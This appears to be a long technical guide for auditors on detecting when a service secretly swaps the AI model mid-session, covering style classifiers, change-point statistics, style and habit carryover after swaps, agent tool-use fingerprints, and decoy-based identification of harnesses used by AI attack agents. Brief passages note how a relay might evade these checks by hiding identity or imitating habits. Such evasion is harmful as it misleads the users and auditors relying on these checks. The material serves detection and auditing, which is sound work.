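A single model can contradict itself about its identity, giving one name in turn 2 and another in turn 8. If DeepSeek says "ChatGPT" 64% of the time, two separate fresh conversations will disagree on whether it is ChatGPT about 46% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.36). Within one session, the model is probably more likely to repeat its first answer, so a contradiction there deserves somewhat more attention than that figure suggests. It gives an auditor reason to look up the model names and signatures for those two turns, since neither statement is credible on its own.

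## Comparing writing style before and after a suspected switch

When the labels are missing, or a reseller could have forged them, the reader can still examine the text of the answers. A program can often tell which model wrote a text, and it is rarely wrong when the same model wrote the rest of the conversation. A swap makes this harder because the later model tends to match the earlier one's style. A program that catches almost nine in ten of a substitute's answers in conversations without a swap may catch only about half of them after one.

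### How a program recognizes a model

A program of this kind is called a classifier. To build one, researchers send the same prompts to several models, collect thousands of answers and train the program to name the model that wrote each answer. Classifiers differ in what they measure:

- **Word and character sequences:** the program counts short sequences, such as pairs of words or groups of two to four characters. It gives extra weight to those that are frequent in one text and rare in others.
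- **Style features:** the program measures things a person could also count, such as sentence length, punctuation, headings, lists and stock phrases. Tian uses 43 of them.
- **Neural classifiers:** a language model converts the whole text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns those into a probability for each candidate. Nobody chooses the features by hand, so it is hard to say why the program reached its verdict.

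In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed or scrambled parts of the text and retrained the classifier to find out what distinguished the models' writing.

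| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the words | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A summary by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice accounts for most of the fingerprint. Even a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, and its best clues were ordinary phrases: "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Those phrases come from 2024 models, so they are no guide to current ones. Formatting alone also identified the model fairly often. Chat models mark headings, bold text and lists with markdown symbols, and each model uses these elements in different proportions.

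Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, so a downshift within a family is harder to detect than a switch to another company's model. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the hardest pair was 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%. A change in sampling settings is unlikely to look like a swap. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart answers that one Llama model had produced under different settings, their accuracy was no better than 60% on any pair.

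Accuracy also depended on the length of the text, rising until about 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and then leveling off. An answer like "Done, I've saved the file" gives a classifier little evidence.

### New versions and missing candidates

A classifier goes out of date when providers update their models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one version from each of five families and tested them on three later versions. For Claude, they trained on Opus 4.6 and tested on Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. The score of a classifier of the kind Sun used fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and to 65.3% when the type of text and the instructions also changed.

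Their own method, ATLAS, did better. It doesn't train a program to choose between families. Instead, it adapts a small open model separately to each family's texts, so that each adaptation predicts that family's next word as well as possible. It then checks which adaptation best predicts the disputed text. If pₖ is the probability that family k's adaptation gives to a word, the word's score for family k is, in its simplest form,

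rₖ = the product, over every other family j, of min(pₖ / pⱼ, 1).

The score is 1 if family k predicts the word best. If another family gives the word four times the probability, the score is at most ¼. ATLAS averages these scores over the text, and because each one lies between 0 and 1, a few strange words can't determine the result. It reached 84.3% on newer versions and 74.3% when the type of text changed too. An auditor could keep it up to date with fairly little data, since 1,000 texts per family were enough for 80.1% on newer versions.

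ATLAS identifies only the model family, though, so it can't detect a switch from Sonnet to Haiku. Ko and colleagues also tested it on isolated texts of 90 to 220 words, without lists, markdown or any earlier conversation. An answer from the middle of a session differs in all these respects, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it.

These classifiers also choose from a fixed list, so they attribute text from an unlisted model to a listed one. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues tested models from companies outside their list and found that ATLAS attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. Kimi's Claude-like style is therefore no better than its use of Claude's name as evidence that Moonshot forwarded a request to Claude. The classifiers are more useful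 for checking whether an answer matches the claimed model's style than for identifying the substitute.

### From scores to a boundary

To look for a swap, an auditor needs one number per answer. A classifier supplies a probability p that the claimed model wrote it, but probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where most of a good classifier's verdicts lie. Researchers therefore often use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

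logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9. Probabilities below 50% give negative values. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Score every assistant turn for the claimed model. Leave out tool results and quoted passages, because the model didn't write them.
2. Score a reference sample, meaning answers known to come from the claimed model, and find the threshold that only 5% of them fall below. These answers should come from similar tasks and a similar point in the conversation.
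3. Look for a place where the scores drop below their earlier level and stay there.
4. Treat the first turn after the drop as the substitute's first answer, until other evidence moves the boundary.

For the third step, a credible boundary separates two stretches whose scores differ persistently. A single low score isn't enough. *LA-CPD* (2026), a study of documents co-written by people and language models, notes that scores vary a good deal between neighbouring sentences from the same source.

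Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, adapt a standard statistical method for finding such boundaries. For a series of N scores and a possible break after score t, they calculate

C(t) = √(t(N − t) / N) × |average of the first t scores − average of the rest|.

A break is most likely where C(t) is largest. The square root lowers C(t) near either end, where one of the averages is based on very few scores.

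Suppose the eight answers in the theatre session score 6, 8, 5, 7, 4, −1, −3 and −2 logits. C is 9.9 for a break after turn 4, 11.0 after turn 5 and 9.0 after turn 6. The method therefore places the break after turn 5, although the service switched models after turn 4. The substitute's first answer still resembled the earlier model's writing and scored 4, close to that model's own answers. An auditor should expect the method to place breaks late and check the metadata for the turn or two before the calculated break.

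C also needs a threshold, because it has a largest value in every session, even an honest one. The auditor can calculate the largest C for many honest sessions and choose a limit that only 5% of them exceed. Testing each turn separately would cause many more false alarms. If each of eight honest turns has an independent 5% chance of a low score, 34% of honest sessions will contain at least one low score.

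Li and colleagues also give more weight to longer passages, whose scores are more reliable. An auditor with a short session could score paragraphs instead of whole answers and weight them by length, although each score would be noisier. Both this method and LA-CPD separate human writing from a model's. Two models in one chat probably differ less than a human and a model do, and the later model has the earlier one's answers in its context.

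### What happens to the fingerprint after a swap

Tian uses the term "contagious fingerprint" for a model's shift toward the style of the conversation it inherits. To measure this shift, he took 200 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and extended each into an eight-turn dialogue. A small Llama model wrote the later user messages before any of the tested models answered, so every model received the same user messages regardless of its earlier replies.

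Each model first completed every dialogue alone. For the swapped version, Tian kept the claimed model's answers to turns 1 to 4 and had a substitute answer from turn 5. He could then compare the substitute's fifth answer after its own four turns with its answer to the same message after the claimed model's four turns. He counted an answer as detected if its score fell below the 5% threshold set from the claimed model's own fifth answers. The main results come from 140 dialogues, 60 of which began with new requests about code, mathematics and facts. The MiniMax results come from 80 dialogues.

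The table shows the share of substituted answers that the neural classifier detected. For the last column, the training data also included answers written after a swap.

| Claimed model → substitute | In the substitute's own dialogue | After a swap | After a swap, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 → Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Sonnet 5.5 → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
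| Sonnet 5.5 → MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% | 57% |

Detection fell sharply for substitutes of Claude Sonnet but only slightly for two of the three substitutes of GPT-6.1 Sol. Open models that Tian ran on his own machines also remained easy to detect, at 96% after a swap. But the results depend as much on the classifier as on the pair of models. A simpler classifier, which combined word and character sequences with style features, detected DeepSeek 83% of the time in DeepSeek's own dialogues but only 43% of the time after it replaced Sol. An auditor with a weak classifier therefore can't rely on the good results for Sol.

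Retraining on swapped dialogues, the obvious remedy, recovered part of the loss for DeepSeek, which was in the training data, but did nothing when Sonnet was replaced by MiniMax, which was not. Tian concludes that retraining restores detection only for substitutes an auditor already knows about. That conclusion fits less well with the results for Haiku, which gained only eight points despite being in the training data, and for MiniMax in place of Sol, which gained twelve without being there. Either way, an auditor rarely knows which substitute to train for. The cheaper model from the same company is both an obvious choice for a reseller and one of the hardest to catch.

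### What the later model picks up

Across ten pairs of models, the swap raised the substitute's score for the claimed model by an average of 6.52 logits (95% confidence interval 5.93 to 7.11). That multiplies the odds by about 680. If the classifier had given an answer a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from the claimed model, this increase would raise that chance to about 40%. These figures describe the classifier's confidence, which may differ from the true probability.

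The later model could be copying the earlier model's phrases, following its content or adopting its style. To separate these explanations, Tian rewrote turns 1 to 4 in several ways, kept the message at turn 5 the same and measured how much the later model's score changed.

- **Restating the history in an outsider's words** removed 2.73 logits of the shift when GPT-6 Luna did the rewriting and 4.33 when Qwen2.5-7B did. The content was still there, so a large part of the effect must depend on how the earlier model expressed it.
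- **Restating it in the substitute's own words** removed 3.61 logits for the open models.
- **Rewriting it in a third model's style** raised the score for that third model by 1.96 logits.
- **Removing the markdown** took away 4.62 logits when the substitute was a cheaper model from the same company.

The rewrite by a third model is the best evidence that style is responsible. If rewriting only disturbed the content, we wouldn't expect it to shift the substitute's answer toward the model that did the rewriting. But some rewrites did lose content. Two people, one of them Tian, checked 100 of them and found important omissions in 6% to 18%, after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. With stricter exclusions, both effects remained but were smaller: the shift toward the third model fell to 1.14 logits and the effect of the substitute's own words to 2.86.

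Copying explains very little of the shift. Only 1.3% of the runs of eight words or word pieces in DeepSeek's answers also appeared in the history, and hiding those runs from the classifier did not change the shift. The substitute's text also gives some evidence of which model came before it. From that text alone, a classifier picked the author of the history from ten candidates 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

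In one experiment, Tian tried to separate style from content by asking two models to rewrite the history in a specified model's style, with three sample passages as a guide. The rewriting removed the original style without producing the requested one, and the classifier attributed 38% of one rewriting model's passages to that model, so he dropped the experiment. The claim about style rests mainly on the rewriting by a third model, where the effect is clear but much smaller than the full 6.52 logits.

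Human readers notice markdown first. Removing it from the history eliminated 63% of the shift for cheaper models from the same company, but only 23% for the open models. A cheaper model from the same company tends to continue the formatting it finds, so a user who watches for a sudden increase in bullet points may miss the kind of swap a service is likely to make. An auditor could score each answer both with and without its markdown. Sun's results suggest that removing markdown reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary answers, but Tian removed it only from the history, so nobody has shown that removing it from the answers helps after a swap.

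The size of the shift doesn't determine whether a swap is detectable. Open models moved a long way toward the claimed model and were still identifiable, presumably because they started so far from it. In the failed style experiment, the two models' original texts were 15 to 24 logits apart, so even a shift of 10 would leave a visible gap. Haiku started closer to the claimed model.

### How long the effect lasts

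Tian reports that the shift decays within one or two turns of the swap and then stays above zero up to turn 12. Tian also reports that the shift is still 6.24 logits six turns after the swap, almost the same as the 6.52 measured in the first answer, which at first seems hard to reconcile with the early decay.

Both statements support a lasting effect and differ only on how much of it fades early. The 6.24 figure comes from a test that Tian specified before he generated the data, and its confidence interval, 5.43 to 7.03, overlaps almost entirely with that of the first measurement. The remark about decay doesn't include a size for it. The two figures may also describe different conversations, since an eight-turn dialogue with a swap after turn 4 has only four later turns, too few for a measurement six turns after the swap. A reader can reasonably assume that the imitation lasts for the rest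 of an ordinary session, perhaps after a small early drop, rather than expect the substitute's own style to emerge after a turn or two.

The effect persists because the substitute still receives the earlier model's answers at every call. When Tian replaced those answers after the swap with the substitute's own restatement of them, most of the lasting effect disappeared for the open models. Compaction might work similarly, although he didn't test that.

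He also found that the beginning of each answer is the part most like the claimed model. His neural classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it misses the later paragraphs of a long answer, where the substitute may be easier to detect.

Part of the effect carried over to an unrelated task, where the shift averaged 1.48 logits. This carryover came mainly from the commercial models and the same-company downgrades, and was weak for most of the open models. Changing the subject therefore gives an auditor a somewhat better chance of seeing the substitute's own style, but doesn't guarantee it.

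### Imitation outside model swaps

Models also adapt to text written by people. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in human dialogues from films, radio interviews and everyday conversations. Each model read at least five turns before it replied. They compared each reply with the preceding turn on length, function words (such as pronouns and articles), names, and the share of words that were new.

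The replies usually resembled the preceding turn more closely than a random line from the same collection did. This held for length in 81% of the model and collection combinations, and for names in all of them. The models often adapted more than the people whose lines they replaced. On most measures, they also tended to match the earlier turns of the speaker they replaced more closely than those of the other speaker. A model swapped in mid-session is in much the same position, because another model wrote the earlier assistant turns.

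Blevins and colleagues suggest that ordinary training is enough to explain fingerprint contagion. A language model learns to continue documents, most of which have one author, so continuing in the same style usually gives the right prediction. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

They also found that models further trained to follow instructions adapted less than models without that training. Larger models adapted slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tian saw a similar pattern when he reversed the swap and had commercial models continue an open model's conversation. Sonnet moved toward the open model by 3.98 logits and Sol by 0.21, while open models that took over a conversation moved by 6.8 to 12.9. Neither study establishes the reason, since the commercial models differ from the open ones in much more than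 size.

The agreement between the studies makes contagion more believable, but it doesn't confirm the detection rates. Blevins and colleagues limited replies to 40 tokens and used human conversations, so they never measured whether a classifier could still identify the model. Those rates come from one author, though he fixed his hypotheses before generating the data and confirmed eight of the nine about the mechanism.

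The scripted user messages are another limitation, because real users react to the answers they get. Tian found an effect of the same size with a simulated user who reacted this way, but real messages from WildChat gave smaller shifts for two of four pairs of open models. The shift was 4.37 logits instead of 8.41 when Gemma continued from OLMo, and 2.35 instead of 8.06 when Mistral did. The loss of detection may therefore be smaller with real users than his main results suggest. His experiments also cover only chat, not working agents.

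### What a flag means

A detection rate is the chance that the program flags a swapped session. The auditor needs to know the chance that a flagged session was swapped, which also depends on how common swaps are.

If 100 of 1,000 sessions contain a swap, a program that flags 5% of sessions without a swap will wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. If it detects 97% of the swaps, it will also correctly flag 97 sessions, so the chance that a flag is correct is 97 / (97 + 45), or 68%. If it detects only 54%, as when Haiku replaces Sonnet, the chance is 54 / (54 + 45), or 55%.

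The 5% is optimistic. Tian aimed for that rate, but 6% to 10% of honest answers actually fell below the threshold, and as many as 12% did in the full results for both classifiers. Such a threshold depends on very few examples, since 5% of 140 answers is seven. The next table shows how the chance that a flag is correct changes if the program flags 10% of honest sessions.

| Swaps detected | Chance of a swap after a flag, 5% of honest sessions flagged | Chance of a swap after a flag, 10% of honest sessions flagged |
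|---|---|---|
| 97% | 68% | 52% |
| 72% | 62% | 44% |
| 54% | 55% | 38% |

Contagion makes a clean result less reliable, and it does so more than it weakens a flag. At 97% detection and 5% false alarms, the program misses three swaps and correctly passes 855 sessions with no swap, so an unflagged session has only a 0.3% chance of containing one. At 54% detection, it misses 46 swaps and the chance rises to 5%, which is still half the auditor's initial estimate of 10%.

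The reliability of a flag also depends heavily on the assumption that one session in ten contains a swap. If only one in a hundred does, and the test catches 54% of swaps and wrongly flags 5% of the other sessions, only 10% of flagged sessions will contain a swap.

More text from the same session improves detection. In a later test with Sonnet and Sol as the claimed models, Tian set the threshold using honest sessions run at the same time and with the same settings, which few auditors could do. From one answer, the neural classifier detected 55% of substitutes and flagged 7% of honest sessions. When he added up the scores of four answers, it detected 77% and flagged 9%. If one session in ten contains a swap, the chance that a flag is correct rises only from 47% to 49%, but the chance that an unflagged session contains a swap falls from 5% to under 3%.

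## Comparing tool use and working habits in agent sessions

An agent's trajectory contains little prose for a style classifier to analyze. It consists mostly of tool calls and their results, and the model may write only a sentence or two between calls. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some interfaces return no prose at all when a model calls a tool, and cites an estimate that 82.8% of commercial agent platforms show tool calls but hide the reasoning behind them.

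Tool calls record a model's decisions, which vary between models. In the theatre session, only the claimed model checks its totals, though it and the substitute might report the same figure in much the same words.

### Habits an auditor can count

Harnesses name their tools differently, so the auditor first has to sort the calls by purpose. *TrajMark* (2026), which proposes a way to mark coding agents' trajectories so that their owner can recognize them, uses five groups: exploring folders, searching, reading files, changing or testing code, and ending the run. The tool's name often isn't enough to sort a call, because one shell tool can read a file, change it or run a test. In those cases the auditor has to look at the command itself.

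After that, the auditor can count:

- how many words the search queries contain, and whether the agent repeats them
- how many files it reads before its first edit
- whether it runs a check after its last change, and which one
- whether it responds to a failed command by retrying, looking for the cause or changing something
- how long its visible reasoning is at each call

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents on a common set of programming problems. A classifier given only their sequences of actions identified the right agent for 85.7% of new trajectories, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Claude 4 read or searched at least twice before its first edit in every task, while GPT-4o did so in 23%. GPT-4o made five or more edits in a row in 32% of tasks, and Claude 4 did so in 3%.

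These models are old, so their habits are no guide to those of current ones. The ten agents also ran in four different harnesses, which must account for some of the accuracy. The counts are also easy to misread. Claude 3.5 solved 11% of the tasks in which it made a long run of edits and 26% of the others, so a long run may mean that the problem got harder. By Oderinwale's count, Claude 4 never tested its code within five steps of an edit, but it did much of its work through shell commands, and the count may have missed tests it ran there.

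Tool-use counts also change during a run when one model is used throughout, because an agent tends to read more at the start and test more at the end. As with writing style, the reference sample should therefore come from the same stage of similar tasks.

### Three pairs of coding tasks

An auditor can also set tasks that bring out a model's habits. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIDAR, a method for identifying the model behind a coding agent using three small programming tasks, each in two versions.

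| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B | Decision of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles blank text | No instruction about testing | The prompt requires a test run before finishing | Does the agent check its work after the last edit? |
| Recover | Run the tests, then fix a function | The first test run works normally | The first test run returns a temporary error | Does it retry, investigate or change something? |
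| Resolve | Trim usernames and put them in lower case, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the original capitals | Does it follow the instructions or the test? |

In one set of runs on the first task, DeepSeek V4 Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked at the related tests and ran them. The repaired function alone would not reveal any of these steps.

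Each of the six versions starts in a new session. LIDAR turns the six trajectories into 272 numbers, of which 144 describe behaviour in a particular version and 128 are averages and spreads across all six. It then measures the distance between this sample x and reference samples m from known models:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m).

Σ records how much each number varies between runs of the same model and how the numbers vary together. A difference in a habit that varies little between runs therefore counts for more than the same difference in one that varies a lot. LIDAR picks the model whose references lie closest overall.

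LIDAR identified the correct model out of 24 for 91.4% of samples in the OpenCode harness, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. The best of the three text-based methods that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried reached between 66.7% and 81.3%. Removing the "resolve" pair lowered LIDAR's accuracy the most, by about seven percentage points.

The results were weaker when some models were missing from the references. Wang, Xie and colleagues kept references for 16 models and tested LIDAR on those and on four others from the same model families. LIDAR accepted and correctly named 71–76% of the samples from the models with references, and wrongly matched 12–15% of the samples from the other four to a model in the references. An honest service would therefore fail to get a supporting verdict in about a quarter of audits or slightly more.

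In a test with six models, a system prompt that hid the model's identity lowered identification accuracy only from 97.2% to 91.7% in one harness and left it at 100% in another. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test a relay that imitates the claimed model's habits or sends recognizable test tasks to the real model.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Wang, Zhao and colleagues use a simpler signal, the tool a model picks when several would do. Their test, AgentProv, might ask the model to schedule a meeting and offer it three tools for creating calendar entries. It shuffles the order of the tools and gives them descriptions of similar length, so the model has little but the names to choose by. AgentProv repeats each of 20 such situations 50 times, for 1,000 choices per service.

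Suppose that in one situation the claimed model picks the three tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the suspect service picks them 40%, 50% and 10%. The squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. AgentProv combines these sums across all 20 situations. To test whether chance could explain the total, it pools the choices from both services and splits them at random into two groups. It repeats the split 1,000 times, recalculating the total each time. If the real total is larger than 95% of the totals from the random splits, AgentProv concludes that the services differ.

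AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 small open models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. Two text-based tests, MET and RUT, also distinguished every pair. But when the provider had added its own system prompt to an unchanged model, MET wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases and RUT in 53%, compared with 7% for AgentProv.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the kind of output each test examines. An added instruction can change the wording of a whole answer, but it rarely changes which tool the model calls, because training has built its tool preferences into the weights. This explanation is plausible, but this part of the study covered only five models. An instruction about the tools themselves could presumably still change that choice.

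LIDAR and AgentProv both compare whole services, and neither can find where in a session the model changed. LIDAR assumes that one model produces the entire sample, and Wang, Xie and colleagues leave for future work the case of agents that change models between steps. A relay that substitutes another model only late in a session could pass LIDAR's test, because each of its short tasks starts afresh. AgentProv needs hundreds of choices between equivalent tools, and an ordinary session may contain none.

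### How a later model takes over habits

To find a switch point, an auditor needs to know how a model behaves when its history contains another model's trajectory. Choi and colleagues found that the later model adopts the earlier one's habits of reasoning and tool use, which they call behaviour transfer. Tian found a similar contagion in writing style.

The agents worked through sequences of related tasks in three settings. In Web Shopping, the agent buys six compatible products, one at a time, on a single budget. In Travel Planning, it adds people whose plans depend on one another to a group trip, such as two travellers who want to share a dinner. In Web Search, it answers a series of questions that add conditions step by step.

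Choi and colleagues used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma 4 31B. They swapped models in both directions after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the tasks, and kept the harness the same. They then compared the later model's work on the remaining tasks with its work on the same tasks in sessions where it had also done the earlier tasks.

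For each habit, let L be the later model's average with its own history, E the earlier model's average with its own history, and S the later model's average after the swap. The normalized shift is

(S − L) / (E − L).

A shift of 0 means the later model kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means it matched the earlier model's. A negative value means it moved away from the earlier model's habit, and a value above 1 means it overshot that habit.

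In Web Shopping, the small Qwen model averaged 3.82 words per search query when continuing its own history, and the large one averaged 8.18. When the small model took over from the large one, the shift was 0.94, meaning its average moved 94% of the way to the large model's. That implies an average of about 7.9 words. When the large model took over from the small one, the shift was 0.85, which implies about 4.5 words. An auditor who expected query length to halve or double at the switch would therefore see little change.

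After inheriting the small model's history, the large model also mentioned checking its work nearly as rarely as the small model did. The clean break in the theatre session, where the substitute stops checking totals at turn 5, is therefore optimistic, because a weaker model might well keep checking after inheriting four turns of careful checks.

### Removing the reasoning or summarizing the history

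The history that changes a model's habits also changes how well it performs. Choi and colleagues scored each run by the percentage of the remaining tasks that the later model completed. They tried three ways of handing over the history: in full, without the earlier model's reasoning, and as a set of summaries. The table gives the average scores for the Qwen pair across the three settings.

| Swap | Later model with its own history | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
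|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large to small | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| Small to large | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |

The small model more than doubled its score when it was given the large model's full history, but removing the reasoning eliminated almost all of that gain. The large model lost nearly 20 points when it was given the small model's history, and summaries recovered about six of those points.

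One possible explanation is that the stronger model had completed more of the earlier tasks, which later ones depend on. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. The effects shrank but mostly kept their direction. In Web Shopping, the small model's gain fell from 34.6 points to 23.5, and the large model's loss from 33.4 to 14.5. The habits may account for some of the remaining effect, but so may the intermediate results in the reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

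Editing the history also reduced the copying. When the small model followed the large one, the shift in query length fell from 0.94 with the full history to 0.44 without the reasoning and −0.17 with summaries. Some copying remained without the reasoning, presumably because the model could still imitate the old search queries. A swap between companies may resemble the condition without reasoning, since the later model usually can't read the earlier one's encrypted reasoning. Choi and colleagues couldn't test the major commercial models because they don't expose their raw reasoning.

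The turns after a compaction are also a good place to look for a swap, because in their Web Search results most habits moved back toward the later model's own after the first compaction. But summarizing can also change a model's habits without a swap. Both Qwen models made roughly eight to ten searches per Web Search task when they continued from a summary, compared with three or four when they continued from their own full history. An auditor could mistake that increase for evidence of a swap.

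The researchers used these findings to design DASH, a method for agents that switch models repeatedly. When a stronger model takes over, DASH summarizes the weaker model's tasks and leaves the stronger model's own work intact. When a weaker model takes over, it receives the history unchanged. With three swaps per sequence, DASH scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, settings and starting order. A simpler method that summarizes both models' work did worse than DASH in 11 of the 16.

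DASH would leave its own trace in the history, which would contain summaries of the weaker model's tasks alongside full trajectories from the stronger one. A reader who knew that the operator used DASH could roughly tell the two models' work apart. The operator would also need a record of which model did each task, and an auditor could ask for it.

### Telling a new harness from a new model

Habits depend on the harness as well as the model. Oderinwale measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often two agents take each action. If p and q are the two sets of frequencies and H measures how unpredictable a set is, the divergence is

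H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

The distance between two agents' action frequencies is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no action in common. The same model in two harnesses differed by 0.533, while models of different generations from one family differed by 0.518. A model trained on another model's trajectories differed from its teacher by only 0.25. A change of harness can therefore look as large as a change of model, and a substitute trained on the claimed model's trajectories may be especially hard to spot.

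Some features of a trajectory depend mainly on the harness. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, used three of them to identify the software behind AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They set up decoy services and watched the requests that arrived:

- Some harnesses mask passwords before the model reads them. If the agent later tries to log in with the masked version, the defender knows that the harness altered it.
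- A harness may stop a command after a fixed time. The decoy leaves a request unanswered and records when the agent gives up.
- Some harnesses run several tool calls at the same time, while others run them one after another.

Using rules based on these signs, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was running in 92% of runs. An auditor who has the trajectory can look for the same signs. If passwords are masked up to turn 4 and readable from turn 5, or commands that used to stop after 30 seconds now run for two minutes, the harness or its settings must have changed, whether or not the model did too. If these features stay the same while the search queries and checks change, a new model becomes more likely, though a new system prompt could have the same effect.

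The model determines how many tool calls to request at once, and the harness determines how they run. In the Web Search tasks of Choi and colleagues, DeepSeek requested several searches at once in 71% of its search turns, and the small Qwen model did so in 2%. An auditor should therefore compare the requests to learn about the model, and when the calls ran to learn about the harness.

Pasquini's figure of 92% comes from decoys built to expose these differences. An ordinary session may contain neither a password nor a slow command, in which case the auditor has to ask the operator for the harness's version history.

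### Which habits survive a handoff

Later models copy the form of search queries more reliably than any other habit. How much work they do is less predictable. The table shows some of Choi and colleagues' measurements for the Qwen pair with the full history.

| Habit | Small model alone | Large model alone | Shift when the large model takes over | Shift when the small model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
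| Queries that contain a number (Web Shopping) | 13% | 42% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Queries with a quoted phrase (Web Search) | 9% | 47% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Turns with several searches at once (Web Search) | 2% | 14% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Longest reasoning passage, in thousands of characters (Travel Planning) | 19.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Searches per task (Web Search) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Calls whose reasoning proposes another search (Web Search) | 73% | 84% | 0.17 | 0.34 |

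Habits with a low shift are useful only if the models differed enough without a swap. The last row has the lowest shifts, but 73% and 84% are so close that an auditor would need a long trajectory to tell them apart. Reasoning length separated DeepSeek from the small Qwen model more clearly. In Web Search, DeepSeek wrote 5,613 characters of reasoning per call and Qwen wrote 752, and the shifts were only 0.21 when DeepSeek took over and 0.10 when Qwen did. After taking over, DeepSeek therefore wrote about 4,600 characters per call and Qwen about 1,240, a difference anyone could see if the reasoning is visible.

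In Web Shopping, however, the same two models nearly matched or overshot the length of each other's opening passage of reasoning. Reasoning length is therefore worth checking, but an unchanged length doesn't rule out a swap.

The number of steps in a run is a poor clue to a model swap. In coding handovers studied by Ganz and colleagues, Haiku had taken 47 steps on average when Opus took over with the full trajectory. Opus then needed about 27 more steps, compared with about 33 if Haiku had continued. The difference would be even harder to notice with GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, whose runs are much shorter and more alike.

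Evidence is scarcest for coding agents, which are among the most likely to change models mid-task. Choi and colleagues tested no coding tasks, and Ganz and colleagues did not measure copied habits. LIDAR shows that models starting afresh differ in how they check edits and recover from errors, but not whether those differences persist after a handoff. AgentProv leaves the same gap for tool preferences. Those preferences persisted when instructions were added, but another model's tool choices in the session history may influence the later model more than instructions do, because they give it examples to follow. None of these studies reports how often habits change abruptly in runs without a swap, so an auditor would have to estimate that rate from the claimed model's runs in the same harness.

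## Judging whether a change in ability points to another model

Users who suspect a model swap usually point first to a sudden mistake by an assistant that was doing well minutes earlier. The mistake is evidence of a swap only to the extent that a substitute, with the claimed model's work already in its history, would fail at such tasks more often than the claimed model does. If the two failure rates are close, the mistake proves little.

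### How often an unchanged model fails

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. When an agent ran the whole set ten times with identical settings, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks were much less stable. The open model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in an average attempt. In five attempts at each task, it solved 76.2% of them at least once but only 49.1% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on about 27%.

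Turning off random sampling doesn't prevent this, because rounding errors and the way servers process requests can still change a word. In two such runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task. A user who saw these runs on consecutive days might well think that a weaker model had produced the first.

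Agents that operate ordinary software can vary even more. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

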